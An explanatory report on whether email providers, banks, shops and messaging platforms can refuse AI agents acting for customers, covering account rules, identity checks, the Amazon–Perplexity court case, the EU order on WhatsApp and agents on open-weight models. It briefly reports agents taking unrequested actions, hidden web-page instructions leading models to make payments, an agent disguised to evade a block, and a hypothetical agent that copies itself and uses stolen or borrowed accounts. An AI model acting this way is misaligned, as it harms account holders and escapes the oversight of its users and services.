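Google (2026) prohibits fake accounts in its general terms, which took effect on 30 July. It also forbids misleading others into thinking that a human created AI-generated content. The workshop's agent could break that rule if it signed its invoice query as "Anna from accounts". In its Gmail policies, Google (2025) also forbids automating the Gmail interface in a way that misleads users. Filtering the owner's mail or sending an honest reply seems acceptable.

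It is less clear whether an agent may open a genuine Gmail account for its owner. An older version of Google's *Gmail Program Policies* banned creating accounts "by automated means". The November 2025 version no longer contains that line, but Google still tells users on its help page *Your account is disabled* not to create fake accounts with bots.

Microsoft's code of conduct holds users accountable for what they do with its services, expressly including AI services that act autonomously. It bans fake accounts and "automating inauthentic activity". Users also may not transfer their login details to another person or entity, so the workshop owner could break the agreement by giving the bookkeeping start-up a Microsoft password, which an access token would avoid. Microsoft updated the agreement on 30 September 2026, but the summary in Microsoft (2026) lists no change to the code of conduct.

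Google and Microsoft can close an account that breaks their rules, and Microsoft can also block individual messages to or from it. A person whose Google account is disabled can't use any Google service that needs a login, or use the account to sign in to other companies' websites. An agent that has used the email address to register for other accounts may lose those too, because it can no longer receive their password resets.

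Google looks for abuse in ways that may catch harmless agents. Singh's *What to do if Gmail bans your AI agent* lists likely triggers, including bursts of similar messages, logins from changing server addresses and token renewals in the middle of the night. Gmail also limits free accounts to 500 messages a day and business accounts to 2,000. Singh works for AgentMail, which sells mailboxes for agents. He gives no figures for how often Google closes agents' accounts. Google lets many owners of closed accounts download at least some of their data, and owners can appeal, so Singh's warning that they can't easily retrieve their mail is too pessimistic.

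### Mailboxes made for agents

AgentMail can create a mailbox with a single request, without the phone check that Gmail uses to limit new accounts. It advertises that automation carries no risk of a ban, but this can only refer to bans by AgentMail itself, since the recipient's provider can still reject the mail.

Other services limit the damage an agent can do. InboxAPI makes the agent's computer solve a calculation before it can open an account, so mass sign-ups take more computing power. Each account is limited to five outside recipients at a time, and a new recipient can replace the least recently used one only after five days of inactivity. Such an account would suit the workshop's agent, which mostly writes to the same few suppliers, but would be useless for spam.

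Nylas' *Set policies on an AI agent inbox* describes sending limits that the customer sets for each agent, such as 200 messages a day for a prototype. Without such a cap, the agent can send as much as the customer's plan allows. Another service, mails.ai, stops suspended accounts from sending but keeps their data while it reviews the case. Under its *Acceptable Use Policy*, it restores an account if its automatic classifier made a mistake.

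These companies have a strong reason to police their customers. If one of them tolerates spam, blocklist operators may list its servers, and mail from all its customers will bounce. Recipients' email providers can therefore influence mailbox services they have no contract with.

### Why a bank account is harder to get

When an email provider closes an agent's mailbox, the agent's operator may need only a few minutes to open another. A bank account is much harder to replace, because the law requires banks to find out who their customers are. In the United States, a bank must collect at least a person's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify their identity with documents or other records. For a company, it usually also asks who owns or controls the business.

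An agent can fill in a bank account application, but the customer must be a person or a company. If the bank closes the account, that customer can't simply choose a new name and start again. In American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound*, Michael Rodriguez of Darwinium, which sells fraud prevention software, said many banks were still debating whether to let agents help with the form.

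After a customer opens an account, the bank has to recognise them each time they return. One method is device binding. When the workshop owner installs the bank's app, the phone creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one in protected hardware and gives the bank the public one, so the bank can recognise later requests from the same phone. Someone who has only the owner's password would have to register a new device, which usually involves further checks.

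Banks also use step-up authentication, which requires more proof for riskier actions. The owner might see the balance with a password alone but need a code or a fingerprint to pay somebody new. If the bank sends a code by text or email, an agent that can read the owner's messages can enter the code itself, as Akoya's *Your customers' AI agents are coming* (2026) points out. But if the bank's app shows the amount and the payee and asks for a fingerprint, the owner has to take part.

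Both methods were designed to keep out strangers, but the workshop's agent isn't a stranger in the usual sense. Chris Ward, who runs business payments at the US bank Truist, raised this problem at a conference covered in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Software that uses the customer's phone, internet address and login looks like the customer to the bank. Ward had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that Truist's systems would distinguish their activity from a customer's.

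### Logging in or using the bank's interface

An agent can get into a bank account by logging in to the bank's website as the customer or by using the bank's data-sharing interface, an API through which the customer can give other companies' software access without sharing a password. The agent often connects through an aggregator, a company that maintains links to thousands of banks. OpenAI's personal finance service, launched in May 2026, reaches more than 12,000 institutions through the aggregator Plaid, according to Callsign (2026), a company that sells authentication to banks. At launch, the service could read accounts but not move money.

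| | Logging in as the customer | Using the data-sharing interface |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank sees | A visit that may look like the customer's | A registered company with the customer's permission |
| What the agent can do | Whatever the customer can, subject to extra checks | Only what the permission covers |
| How the bank refuses | Blocks the visit, demands more proof or locks the account | Cancels the permission or the company's access |
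| Risk to the customer from refusal | Losing access to their own account | Losing the agent's service |

Many customers don't understand the difference. Akoya cites a 2021 survey by The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, in which 73% of people who used financial apps didn't know that apps had their banking login. It also found that 78% didn't know a deleted app could keep collecting data.

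Akoya, itself an aggregator, argues that banks should steer agents to the interface, where banks can see who is asking for data and withdraw permission. Callsign, by contrast, argues that banks can see least through the interface. A bank's website can record how a visitor types and moves the pointer, but an interface receives only a request. If a criminal has stolen an agent's credentials or is deceiving its owner, that request may look normal.

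Both companies describe a real problem, and each sells a product to address the one it describes. The interface gives the bank better evidence of which company is acting and with what permission, but less evidence of what the human is doing or whether one is involved at the time. A bank that wants both kinds of evidence could accept requests through the interface and ask customers to approve unusual payments on their phones.

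### What banks have done

In October 2026, several large US banks publicly stated their position on AI agents. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that unvetted agents were getting into customers' accounts. Some had reportedly attempted actions that their users didn't seem to have requested. Reuters couldn't immediately confirm those cases, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

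The blocking itself is better supported, because bank executives have described it. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) quotes JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, as saying the bank would not let in "just any outside agent" because that would be too risky for its clients and itself. Richard Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, said the company blocked unauthorised agents to keep control over authentication and the customer's experience. An unnamed source said Morgan Stanley had also blocked third-party agents, although it had not seen any go rogue.

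Wurster receives a daily count of blocked agents and said there were not many, because few people use agents for their finances that way. That may be true, but Schwab's count would miss any agent that passed for a customer.

Many banks struggle to recognise agents. Darwinium surveyed 500 people responsible for fraud, risk and security at organisations in the US and the UK. Of those at banks, 52% said they couldn't distinguish good agent traffic from bad, compared with an average of about 40% across industries. The figure for banks is approximate because banks and financial technology companies made up only 40% of the sample, or about 200 people. Darwinium also benefits if banks seem to need help, but Ward's doubts about Truist's systems are consistent with the survey's finding.

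Across all industries in the survey, 48% of respondents let legitimate agents in by default and check for problems afterwards, while 31% block agents they haven't expressly allowed. Respondents estimated that blocking legitimate bots cost their organisations an average of $3 million a year in lost revenue. As American Banker notes, a bank that can't tell agents apart has to accept either this kind of loss or more fraud.

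Some financial companies instead allow agents under tighter limits. In May 2026, the US brokerage Robinhood launched agent accounts that keep money separate from the customer's other funds. Customers can set a spending limit and shut the agent off with one tap, but they bear all the risk of its orders. Qonto, which provides accounts to European businesses, runs its own server that lets an agent issue payment cards and request several transfers at once. With a separate account for its agent, the workshop could set aside enough for its timber bills and let the agent pay only from that money.

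### Who pays for access to the data?

Banks can also discourage agents through the rules or prices they set for their data-sharing interfaces. British banks have less freedom to do this than US banks. Since 2018, rules derived from an EU payments law have required British banks to provide standard interfaces, which handled 24 billion requests in 2025.

In the United States, Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to their financial data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued detailed rules in October 2024, which would have stopped banks from charging for access. By August 2026, a federal court had barred the CFPB from enforcing the rules while the agency reconsidered them, according to Akoya. Consumers still had the statutory right, but banks and aggregators had to settle many of the practical terms between themselves.

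Andrusko (2025) wrote in *The API Battleground* that JPMorgan had threatened to charge the leading aggregators $300 million a year for access. The threat led to paid agreements rather than a general cut-off. In November 2025, CNBC reported that JPMorgan had reached such agreements with the companies, including Plaid, that make more than 95% of these data requests.

High API prices could push agents onto banks' websites. Andrusko, who invests in start-ups at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, suggests that companies shut out of an API could use software that operates the website as a person would. Conversely, Callsign says that banks that block agents on their websites push them towards the API.

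Customers may also limit banks' ability to refuse agents. Andrusko recalls that when banks tried to block Plaid, many customers were more willing to leave their bank than to give up their financial app. Dimon can probably refuse unknown agents without losing many customers while few people use agents for banking, but that would be harder if millions of customers relied on them.

### When the customer lets the agent in

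Identity checks make banks stricter than email providers, but these checks only establish who owns an account. A customer can pass every check and then give an agent the login. According to an unnamed banking source cited by Dunya News, banks usually flag and block transactions made this way, but they can't treat them as unauthorised if the customer shared the login. The customer may also enter the codes that the bank sends.

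At the same conference as Ward, Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, said a bank would need to confirm that it has the right human and the right agent, that the agent has permission to act, and that the human intended what the agent did. An identity check at account opening helps confirm only who the human is. A limited permission at the interface can help identify the agent and what it may do. Neither shows whether the customer wanted a particular payment.

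The customer's intention is especially hard to judge when someone has deceived them. Suppose a criminal poses as the timber supplier and sends the workshop owner new bank details, and the owner tells the agent to pay. The bank may see nothing wrong, because the instruction really did come from its customer. If the owner had made the payment by hand, the bank could have shown a warning or noticed signs of hesitation.

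Even without agents, people in Britain lost £576.4 million in 2025 to scams in which they authorised a payment themselves, according to figures from the trade association UK Finance that Callsign cites. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse victims up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. The banks therefore have a financial reason to question a payment even when the customer has approved it.

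A criminal can also deceive the agent without involving its owner. In tests by the security company Zscaler, hidden instructions in web pages led four of 26 AI models to make payments. A bank can reduce the damage with spending limits, delays for new payees and confirmation on the customer's phone, none of which requires the bank to recognise the agent.

A person can open a bank account under their real name and then knowingly let a criminal's agent move money through it, much as "money mules" already do for human criminals. The identity check can't prevent this, but it gives the bank a real name to investigate. If the bank closes the account, the criminal needs another person who can pass the checks, who is much harder to find than another email address.

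## May a service lawfully refuse an agent sent by its own customer?

Suppose the timber supplier no longer wants the workshop's agent on its website. It can block the agent, ban agents in its terms of use, or sue the start-up that runs the agent if the visits continue. A service may be free to take one of these steps and still fail at another.

Blocking is the simplest way to refuse an agent. A business can generally decide which programs can access its website, without first getting permission from a judge or anyone else. The main exceptions come from rules for particular industries, such as the open-banking rules for British banks, and from competition law, which limits what dominant companies may do.

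A ban in the terms of use is part of a contract, so it binds whoever accepted the terms, normally the account holder. The workshop owner accepted them when opening an account with the supplier, but the bookkeeping start-up may never have accepted them. The supplier can enforce the ban by closing the owner's account, but then it loses a customer who was trying to pay. eBay's user agreement also allows eBay to close accounts as a penalty.

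To stop the start-up itself, the supplier would probably want a law that also applies to outsiders. In the United States the obvious candidate is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law of 1986. A company that sues under it must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer (in practice, almost any computer on the internet) without authorisation or beyond what was authorised. It must also show that the defendant obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year, as the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. Amazon tried to use this law against Perplexity.

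### How Amazon tried to keep Comet out

Perplexity, the AI search company that Cloudflare removed from its verified bots, also makes a web browser called Comet. Its agent, the Assistant, can find and buy products through the customer's own Amazon account. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise the company's AI products in its store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a user-agent label that would have let Amazon identify and block it.

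According to Amazon's complaint, as reported by PPC Land, Amazon then set up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of private customer accounts, and Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours to get around it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome, identify its agents openly and respect Amazon's decisions about them.

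Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. Amazon publicly accused Perplexity of trespassing with "code rather than a lockpick", and Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. Amazon had to show that it was likely to win and that waiting for the final judgment would cause it harm that is hard to repair. Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*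 In her view the customers' permission didn't matter.

She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Power Ventures ran a website that brought people's social media accounts together, and its users had willingly given it their Facebook logins. According to Mondaq's summary, the court held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even when users have shared their passwords, and that the access is unauthorised if the company continues after receiving a letter telling it to stop. The precedent seemed to fit Comet closely, because Amazon had sent Perplexity such a letter and Perplexity had continued.

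Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit paused the injunction before it could take effect on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). By Amazon's account, its technical barrier had kept Comet out for less than a day.

### Who accessed Amazon's computers?

On appeal, Perplexity argued that the "only relevant access" to Amazon's servers was by people using the Comet browser (SiliconANGLE, 2026). At a hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the customer might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent and said the law was "not really built" for AI, according to Stockopedia.

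On 4 August 2026 Tung, Hinderaker and Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, vacated the injunction. They interpreted "access" as entering a computer system, and the word "whoever" in the law as meaning a person, not a piece of software. The Assistant therefore couldn't be the one that had accessed Amazon. It had to be either the customer or Perplexity, and to decide between them the judges looked at how the Assistant works:

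1. The customer asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The customer's computer carries out the instructions and communicates with Amazon.

Perplexity's servers don't contact Amazon's directly in this arrangement, so the court concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. In *Power Ventures*, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. The judges could therefore leave that precedent in place. They also didn't need to decide whether Amazon's refusal outweighed its customers' permission, because that question would arise only if Perplexity itself had accessed the computers.

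California's law is broader and also covers causing someone else's access. Perplexity's instructions arguably cause the Assistant's clicks, but the judges considered the customer responsible under that law too.

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm unconvincing. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the court considered this weak and abstract, and it was not persuaded by Amazon's cybersecurity concerns. Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

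Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) repeats an earlier description of the district court's ruling as "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to AI agents. But the appeal court's distinction is not very satisfying for a shop. Amazon would receive the same order from the same account whether Perplexity's servers sent their instructions to a browser on the customer's laptop or to one in the cloud. Under the August ruling, Perplexity's liability could depend on which browser it used.

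### Why a hosted agent is easier to sue

The workshop's agent runs in a browser on the start-up's cloud computers, which contact the supplier's website directly. If the supplier told the start-up in writing to stay away and the agent kept logging in, the facts would be closer to *Power Ventures* than to Comet. The law firm Cooley warns developers that the court indicated the result might change if an AI company's servers communicated directly with the website or if the company had more control over its agent.

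The agent's independence could also matter. The court noted that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", in a passage reproduced by ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). A customer who asks Comet to find a particular saw blade is plainly directing the visit. This is less clear for a workshop owner who told an agent in January to reorder whatever ran low and had forgotten about it by June. The judges did not decide how much independence would be too much.

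Agents that run on the customer's own machine were already the hardest for services to recognise, and this result makes their makers the hardest to sue for hacking. An operator that expects to be blocked or sued therefore has a reason to move its agent onto its customers' machines.

The ruling is narrow, however. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no other federal appeals court had considered how the CFAA applies to such agents, so courts elsewhere in the country may disagree. The judges assessed only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far, and they sent the case back to the district court. They also left Amazon free to bring other claims, including for breach of contract. The decision did not require Amazon to let Comet in. Amazon could still block the browser if it found a way to recognise it,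 or close the accounts of customers who used it.

### From hacking law to contract and blocking

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case. It argued that the judges had not given the district court's findings of fact the deference that precedent required. It also warned that the ruling weakened website owners' control over "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents", according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court denied the request on 10 September.

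Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the complaint as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeal court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how the Assistant communicates with Amazon, because the August ruling depended on the finding that Perplexity's servers do not contact Amazon's.

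For a contract claim, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had accepted Amazon's conditions of use, as Amazon's customers had, or that Perplexity was legally responsible for its users' breaches. Amazon could sue the users, but a shop has little to gain from taking its own customers to court over a small purchase.

Amazon had already blocked another agent without going to court. Meta released its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026, and Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from it. Meta declined, and on the evening of 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, even though the two companies are business partners. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke the conditions they had agreed to. Bishop (2026) reported the block that night in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

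Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, so Amazon must have recognised the agent in some other way. It may have used Muse's IP addresses, since Muse runs in the cloud. If Muse's requests come from Meta's computers and Meta deliberately evaded the block, Amazon might have a stronger hacking claim against Meta than it had against Perplexity.

For now, a service's power to refuse agents seems to depend more on its ability to recognise them than on anti-hacking law. Amazon spent nine months in court over Comet and lost, but it began blocking Muse within weeks of the agent's release. Meta could find a way around the block, as Amazon says Perplexity did with Comet.

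### The shop's case and the shopper's case

Amazon argues that companies that offer to buy from another business should do so openly and respect that business's decision not to take part. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which needs the cooperation of the restaurants whose meals it sells.

The comparison with delivery apps is weaker than it looks, because a delivery app runs its own marketplace, while people who use Comet or Muse shop in their own Amazon accounts. A closer comparison might be a personal assistant sent out with a customer's shopping list. Amazon would presumably fill that order without asking who the assistant worked for.

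Security is a better reason for caution. Amazon argued in its request for a rehearing that website owners are best placed to guard against agents' "rogue actions and unintended consequences". It also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. If a criminal stole many Amazon passwords from an agent's operator, Amazon would have to deal with the hijacked accounts. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" and uses them from secure storage. That reduces the danger from a confused or manipulated agent, but a thief might still attack the storage.

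Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and so show people products chosen without using their shopping history. This harms customers only if they wanted the personalised recommendations, and someone who sends an agent may be trying to avoid them. Amazon loses something either way. According to PPC Land, it earned $68.6 billion from a business that depends on people seeing ads while they browse. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports Perplexity's argument that Amazon wants to "bombard" shoppers with ads and promote its own AI tools.

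On the shopper's side, Perplexity argues that people have a right to choose the software they use. The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation supported it on appeal in a brief filed with Firefox maker Mozilla, the AI research group EleutherAI and others (EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026)). Browser makers have a stake in the outcome because a browser is also a program that visits websites on its user's behalf.

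The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University and the American Civil Liberties Union raised a concern about journalists and researchers, who study online platforms with scrapers and browser extensions, often through accounts that volunteers let them use. If a platform's objection were enough to turn such a visit into hacking, the platform could use the CFAA against people investigating it. This is probably the best reason to reject Amazon's interpretation of the law, even for someone who thinks shops should be free to turn agents away.

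Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is harder to fault. An agent can follow its user's wishes and still tell the shop what it is. But Amazon demanded this of Perplexity after telling the company that its agents were not welcome, and TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported in September that Amazon also planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI. Both companies have agents that identify themselves, so if Amazon refuses those too, operators gain nothing on Amazon by identifying their agents.

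### WhatsApp's ban on rival chatbots

Meta wanted Muse to have access to Amazon, but it had been keeping other companies' AI products off its own messaging service, WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025 Meta announced new terms for WhatsApp's business API, which companies use to exchange messages with customers. The terms excluded providers whose main service was AI. A furniture shop could still have a chatbot answer questions about deliveries, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT as a contact. According to Verdict, Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, was the only one left on WhatsApp from 15 January 2026.

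The European Commission opened an investigation into Meta on 4 December 2025 and sent the company its formal objections on 9 February 2026. EU competition law, which the Commission enforces, forbids a company to abuse a dominant position in a market. The Commission's preliminary view was that Meta probably dominated consumer messaging in Europe, mainly through WhatsApp, and was probably abusing that position by shutting out rival AI assistants. The Commission considered WhatsApp an important way for those assistants to reach people.

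On 4 March, Meta let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee. The European Commission found that, at first sight, the fee had the same effect as the ban. On 9 June, it ordered Meta to restore access on the earlier terms (European Commission, 2026). The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said competitors could not afford the fee but gave no further details, according to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026).

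The order is an interim measure, which the Commission can impose before a final decision if competition would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. Ribera said in the Law Society Gazette's *Meta's AI rivals must have WhatsApp access* (2026) that in fast-moving markets "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted". The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual revenue.

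Meta said it would appeal, complaining that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a product for free while many European businesses pay for it. Meta has a point, since OpenAI can afford to pay for messaging. But a fee high enough to deter OpenAI would be an even bigger obstacle for small competitors, and the Commission is concerned about them too.

The Commission published its full decision in October 2026. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

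### Which refusals could break competition law?

The WhatsApp order concerns chatbots that people choose to message and that use an API Meta provides for businesses. It does not give customers a general right to send agents to any service. An agent that logs in to a customer's account and acts there raises questions about passwords, payments and mistaken purchases that hardly arise with a chatbot.

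The rules on dominance also apply to few companies. They don't stop the timber supplier from refusing every agent in Europe, because the workshop can buy its timber elsewhere. To apply them to Amazon, SAP or a large bank, a competition authority would first have to define the company's market and show that the company dominates it. That usually takes years, although interim measures can shorten the wait.

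The reasoning in the WhatsApp case could matter to dominant companies outside messaging. The Commission emphasised that Meta had built the interface for other companies and had previously kept it open to them. A dominant platform that opens to outside developers and later excludes their AI products may therefore be at greater legal risk than one that never had an API. Charging them more may not avoid the problem, since the Commission treated Meta's fee much like a ban. If a regulator found SAP dominant, SAP might have to consider this when it sets its prices for outside agents in 2027.

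A dominant company would also need good evidence for its stated reasons. Agents can put a real load on a platform, as they did at SAP, but the Commission was not persuaded that technical pressures justified Meta's ban. A security rule would probably be easier to defend if the platform's own agent had to meet it too. Meta's ban left Meta AI as the only assistant on WhatsApp, so the ban looked like a way to protect Meta AI from competitors.

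Competition authorities also act more slowly than a service can block agents. The Commission issued its order almost five months after the WhatsApp ban took effect, even though it used a procedure meant for urgent cases. A dominant service that refuses agents for a few days during an attack is unlikely to face such an order before the refusal ends. If it keeps them out for months while promoting its own agent, it may have to let them back in.

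## Can refusal reach agents built on open-weight models?

Amazon could write to Perplexity, and the European Commission could give orders to Meta, because each dispute involved a company they could identify and contact. But anyone can download an open-weight model, connect it to open-source agent software and send the agent onto the web without telling anybody. The model's developer cannot recall it, and there may be no company to contact. A service's ability to refuse such an agent depends more on whose accounts the agent uses than on the model.

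### Services refuse visitors, not models

The argument that refusal still works is that a service can refuse an agent without knowing which model chose the action or asking the model's developer for help. The timber supplier's email provider can reject a message this way, and the workshop's bank can cancel an access token. The token stops working whether the agent runs on a closed model or on weights that somebody downloaded a year ago, and the operator can't restore it by retraining or replacing the model.

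Other ways of controlling a published model are weak. Barnett and colleagues list two technologies that might help, models that run only on particular hardware and models that nobody can retrain to unlock dangerous abilities. In 2025 they gave both their lowest readiness rating, for ideas without a working prototype. The remaining points of control are the companies that rent out computers and the services on which agents act. If every service refuses an agent, it can still write text and code on the machine it runs on, but it can't send mail, hire anyone or move money.

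The argument that refusal can't reach open-weight agents starts with the difficulty of recognizing them. An open-weight agent doesn't have to sign its requests. It can run on a home internet connection with a good reputation and work in a browser where a person has already logged in. A service can cancel a token in seconds, but it first needs a reason to cancel that particular one.

This objection applies equally to local agents that run on closed models, such as Claude for Chrome. Open weights don't make an agent harder to detect, but they remove a second chance to stop it. A service that has trouble with an agent running on a closed model can complain to the developer, who can search its records and cut off the customer responsible. The model may also refuse a task because of the developer's rules, as when Claude models declined to solve a CAPTCHA. With downloaded weights, the developer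 has no records of use, and the operator can train the model to ignore such rules.

### What tests on closed models suggest

In the most thorough test of website defences, by Fayolle and colleagues, the two agents that got through all nine defences ran on Anthropic's Claude models. The study identifies none of the models it tested as open-weight, so it is an inference that an open-weight agent would get through as well.

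Most of the defences would probably treat an agent the same way if it ran on an open-weight model, because they examine the visitor's address and browser, which stay the same when the operator changes the model. Cloudflare's free bot-fighting tool, for example, blocked only visits from known data centres. It let in even simple download programs that openly identified themselves, which the researchers attributed to the good reputation of their university's addresses. OpenClaw is open source, so its users can connect it to an open-weight model without changing anything else.

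CAPTCHAs are different because they test what the model can do. Claude for Chrome, running Opus 4.5, found the right place on the screen in the Prosopo CAPTCHA but failed because it didn't manage to click it. A weaker model might fail more often.

Lugoloobi and colleagues provide a rough comparison of skill. They gave 14 models the same 75 questions to answer by browsing Wikipedia, with at most 40 steps per question. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 65%. The best open-weight model that the researchers ran themselves, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63%, and the weakest answered 3%. A good open-weight model could therefore operate a browser in early 2026, and newer ones are probably better at it, though looking things up on Wikipedia is a different task from getting past a CAPTCHA.

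The more encouraging results should also hold for agents built on open-weight models, because the fingerprints that separated agents from people came mainly from the agent software and the machine it ran on. A detector trained on OpenClaw's browser traits should still recognise OpenClaw when it runs on a different model, but a detector that relies on the timing of OpenClaw's actions may need new examples.

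### A company's hosted agent

Suppose the bookkeeping start-up stops renting its model and runs downloaded weights on rented machines instead. The timber supplier won't notice, because it can't identify the model from the cloud computers the agent's requests come from, the browser, or the signature, if the start-up signs them. All of these are the same as before.

The supplier can tell whom to refuse without knowing which model the agent uses. Cloudflare has proposed that intermediaries between an agent's operator and a website add a line to each request naming the operator. Its example names OpenAI, but the start-up could put its own name there whatever model it used. If the line is missing but a browser-rental company such as Browserbase signs the requests, the supplier can at least complain to that company.

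The email provider can disable the start-up's app for every customer, the bank can end the start-up's access to the data-sharing interface, and the supplier can block the start-up's signature or addresses. These refusals may last longer than a developer's, because the start-up might replace a withdrawn model by the next day, but a new model wouldn't restore a cancelled registration.

After a refusal, the start-up will probably contact the service, fix the fault and ask for its access back, since its customers are waiting for their bills to be paid. It could disguise the agent instead, but it would risk a lawsuit and losing its registrations with other services. Open weights make very little difference to this kind of operator.

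Open weights matter more if the fault lies in the model itself. Hundreds of companies might run the same weights, and no developer could repair or withdraw all the copies. Each service would have to deal with those companies one by one, or find some way to recognise the model.

### A person's local agent

Now suppose the workshop owner installs OpenClaw on the office computer with an open-weight model small enough to run there. The owner may prefer this because screenshots of the workshop's bank account then never leave the building. Nobody else operates the agent, so the owner is also its operator.

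The bank sees the workshop's usual address and browser and, if the owner has logged in, a session it has already approved. It may also see a pointer that jumps or typing that is too regular, but it can't be sure what that means.

Cloudflare's plans for agent identity mostly concern agents hosted somewhere other than the user's device. According to Rijo, its November 2026 paper covers these agents and treats local ones such as OpenClaw separately near the end. The separation makes sense because Cloudflare is mainly concerned with intermediaries that hide the user from the website. With a local agent, the website sees the user's own machine and account but not the agent.

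The bank can end the session, hold a payment or lock the account, but each of these steps also affects the owner, because the agent has no separate identity that the bank could refuse. For the same reason, if the bank closes the account, the agent can't continue elsewhere unless the owner opens another one. After a milder refusal, such as a request to confirm a payment by fingerprint, the owner will either confirm it or discover that the agent has made a mistake.

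Whether a service can refuse agents built on open-weight models depends on what it wants to prevent. A bank that wants to stop payments its customer didn't intend can use spending limits and confirmations without knowing that an agent is involved. eBay wants to keep all unapproved agents off its website, so it has to recognise each one. It may never notice an agent that slowly compares second-hand band saws for its owner. eBay also has no developer to complain to and can only take the matter up with the customer who runs the agent.

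### An agent that nobody answers for

Some agents have no operator a service could hold responsible. A criminal may run the agent under false names, or the person who started it may have abandoned it. In the scenario that most worries emergency planners, the agent has copied itself to machines without anyone's permission. It still needs accounts, which it might borrow from a willing or deceived person, buy from someone who opened them to sell, or steal.

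The service sees a real customer's name on the account, and perhaps a record that the customer passed an identity check. If the account is stolen, the device or location may suddenly change, and the victim may complain. A bought account may look like any new customer's. If the account is borrowed, the service may see nothing unusual until money starts to move.

The service can close the account, cancel its tokens and freeze its money. But the name on the account belongs to a victim or an accomplice, so closing it doesn't hurt the operator's reputation, and the service has nobody to negotiate with. Suing is no easier, because the difficult part, as Techdirt pointed out after the Comet ruling, is working out which person accessed the service. If an agent has copied itself, a court may not find anyone within its reach.

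After a refusal, the agent moves on to another account, and the outcome depends on speed. Suppose it obtains ten accounts a day and services take an average of three days to close each one. At any time it will have about 30 working accounts:

10 × 3 = 30

If services close accounts after one day, the agent will have about ten. Speed also affects whether the agent makes money. In an invented example, an account costs $20 to obtain and brings in $10 a day. The agent makes a $10 profit if the account lasts three days but loses $10 if it lasts only one. An agent that has to pay for its own computers can't keep losing money on every account, so services could make it run out of money without ever keeping it out completely.

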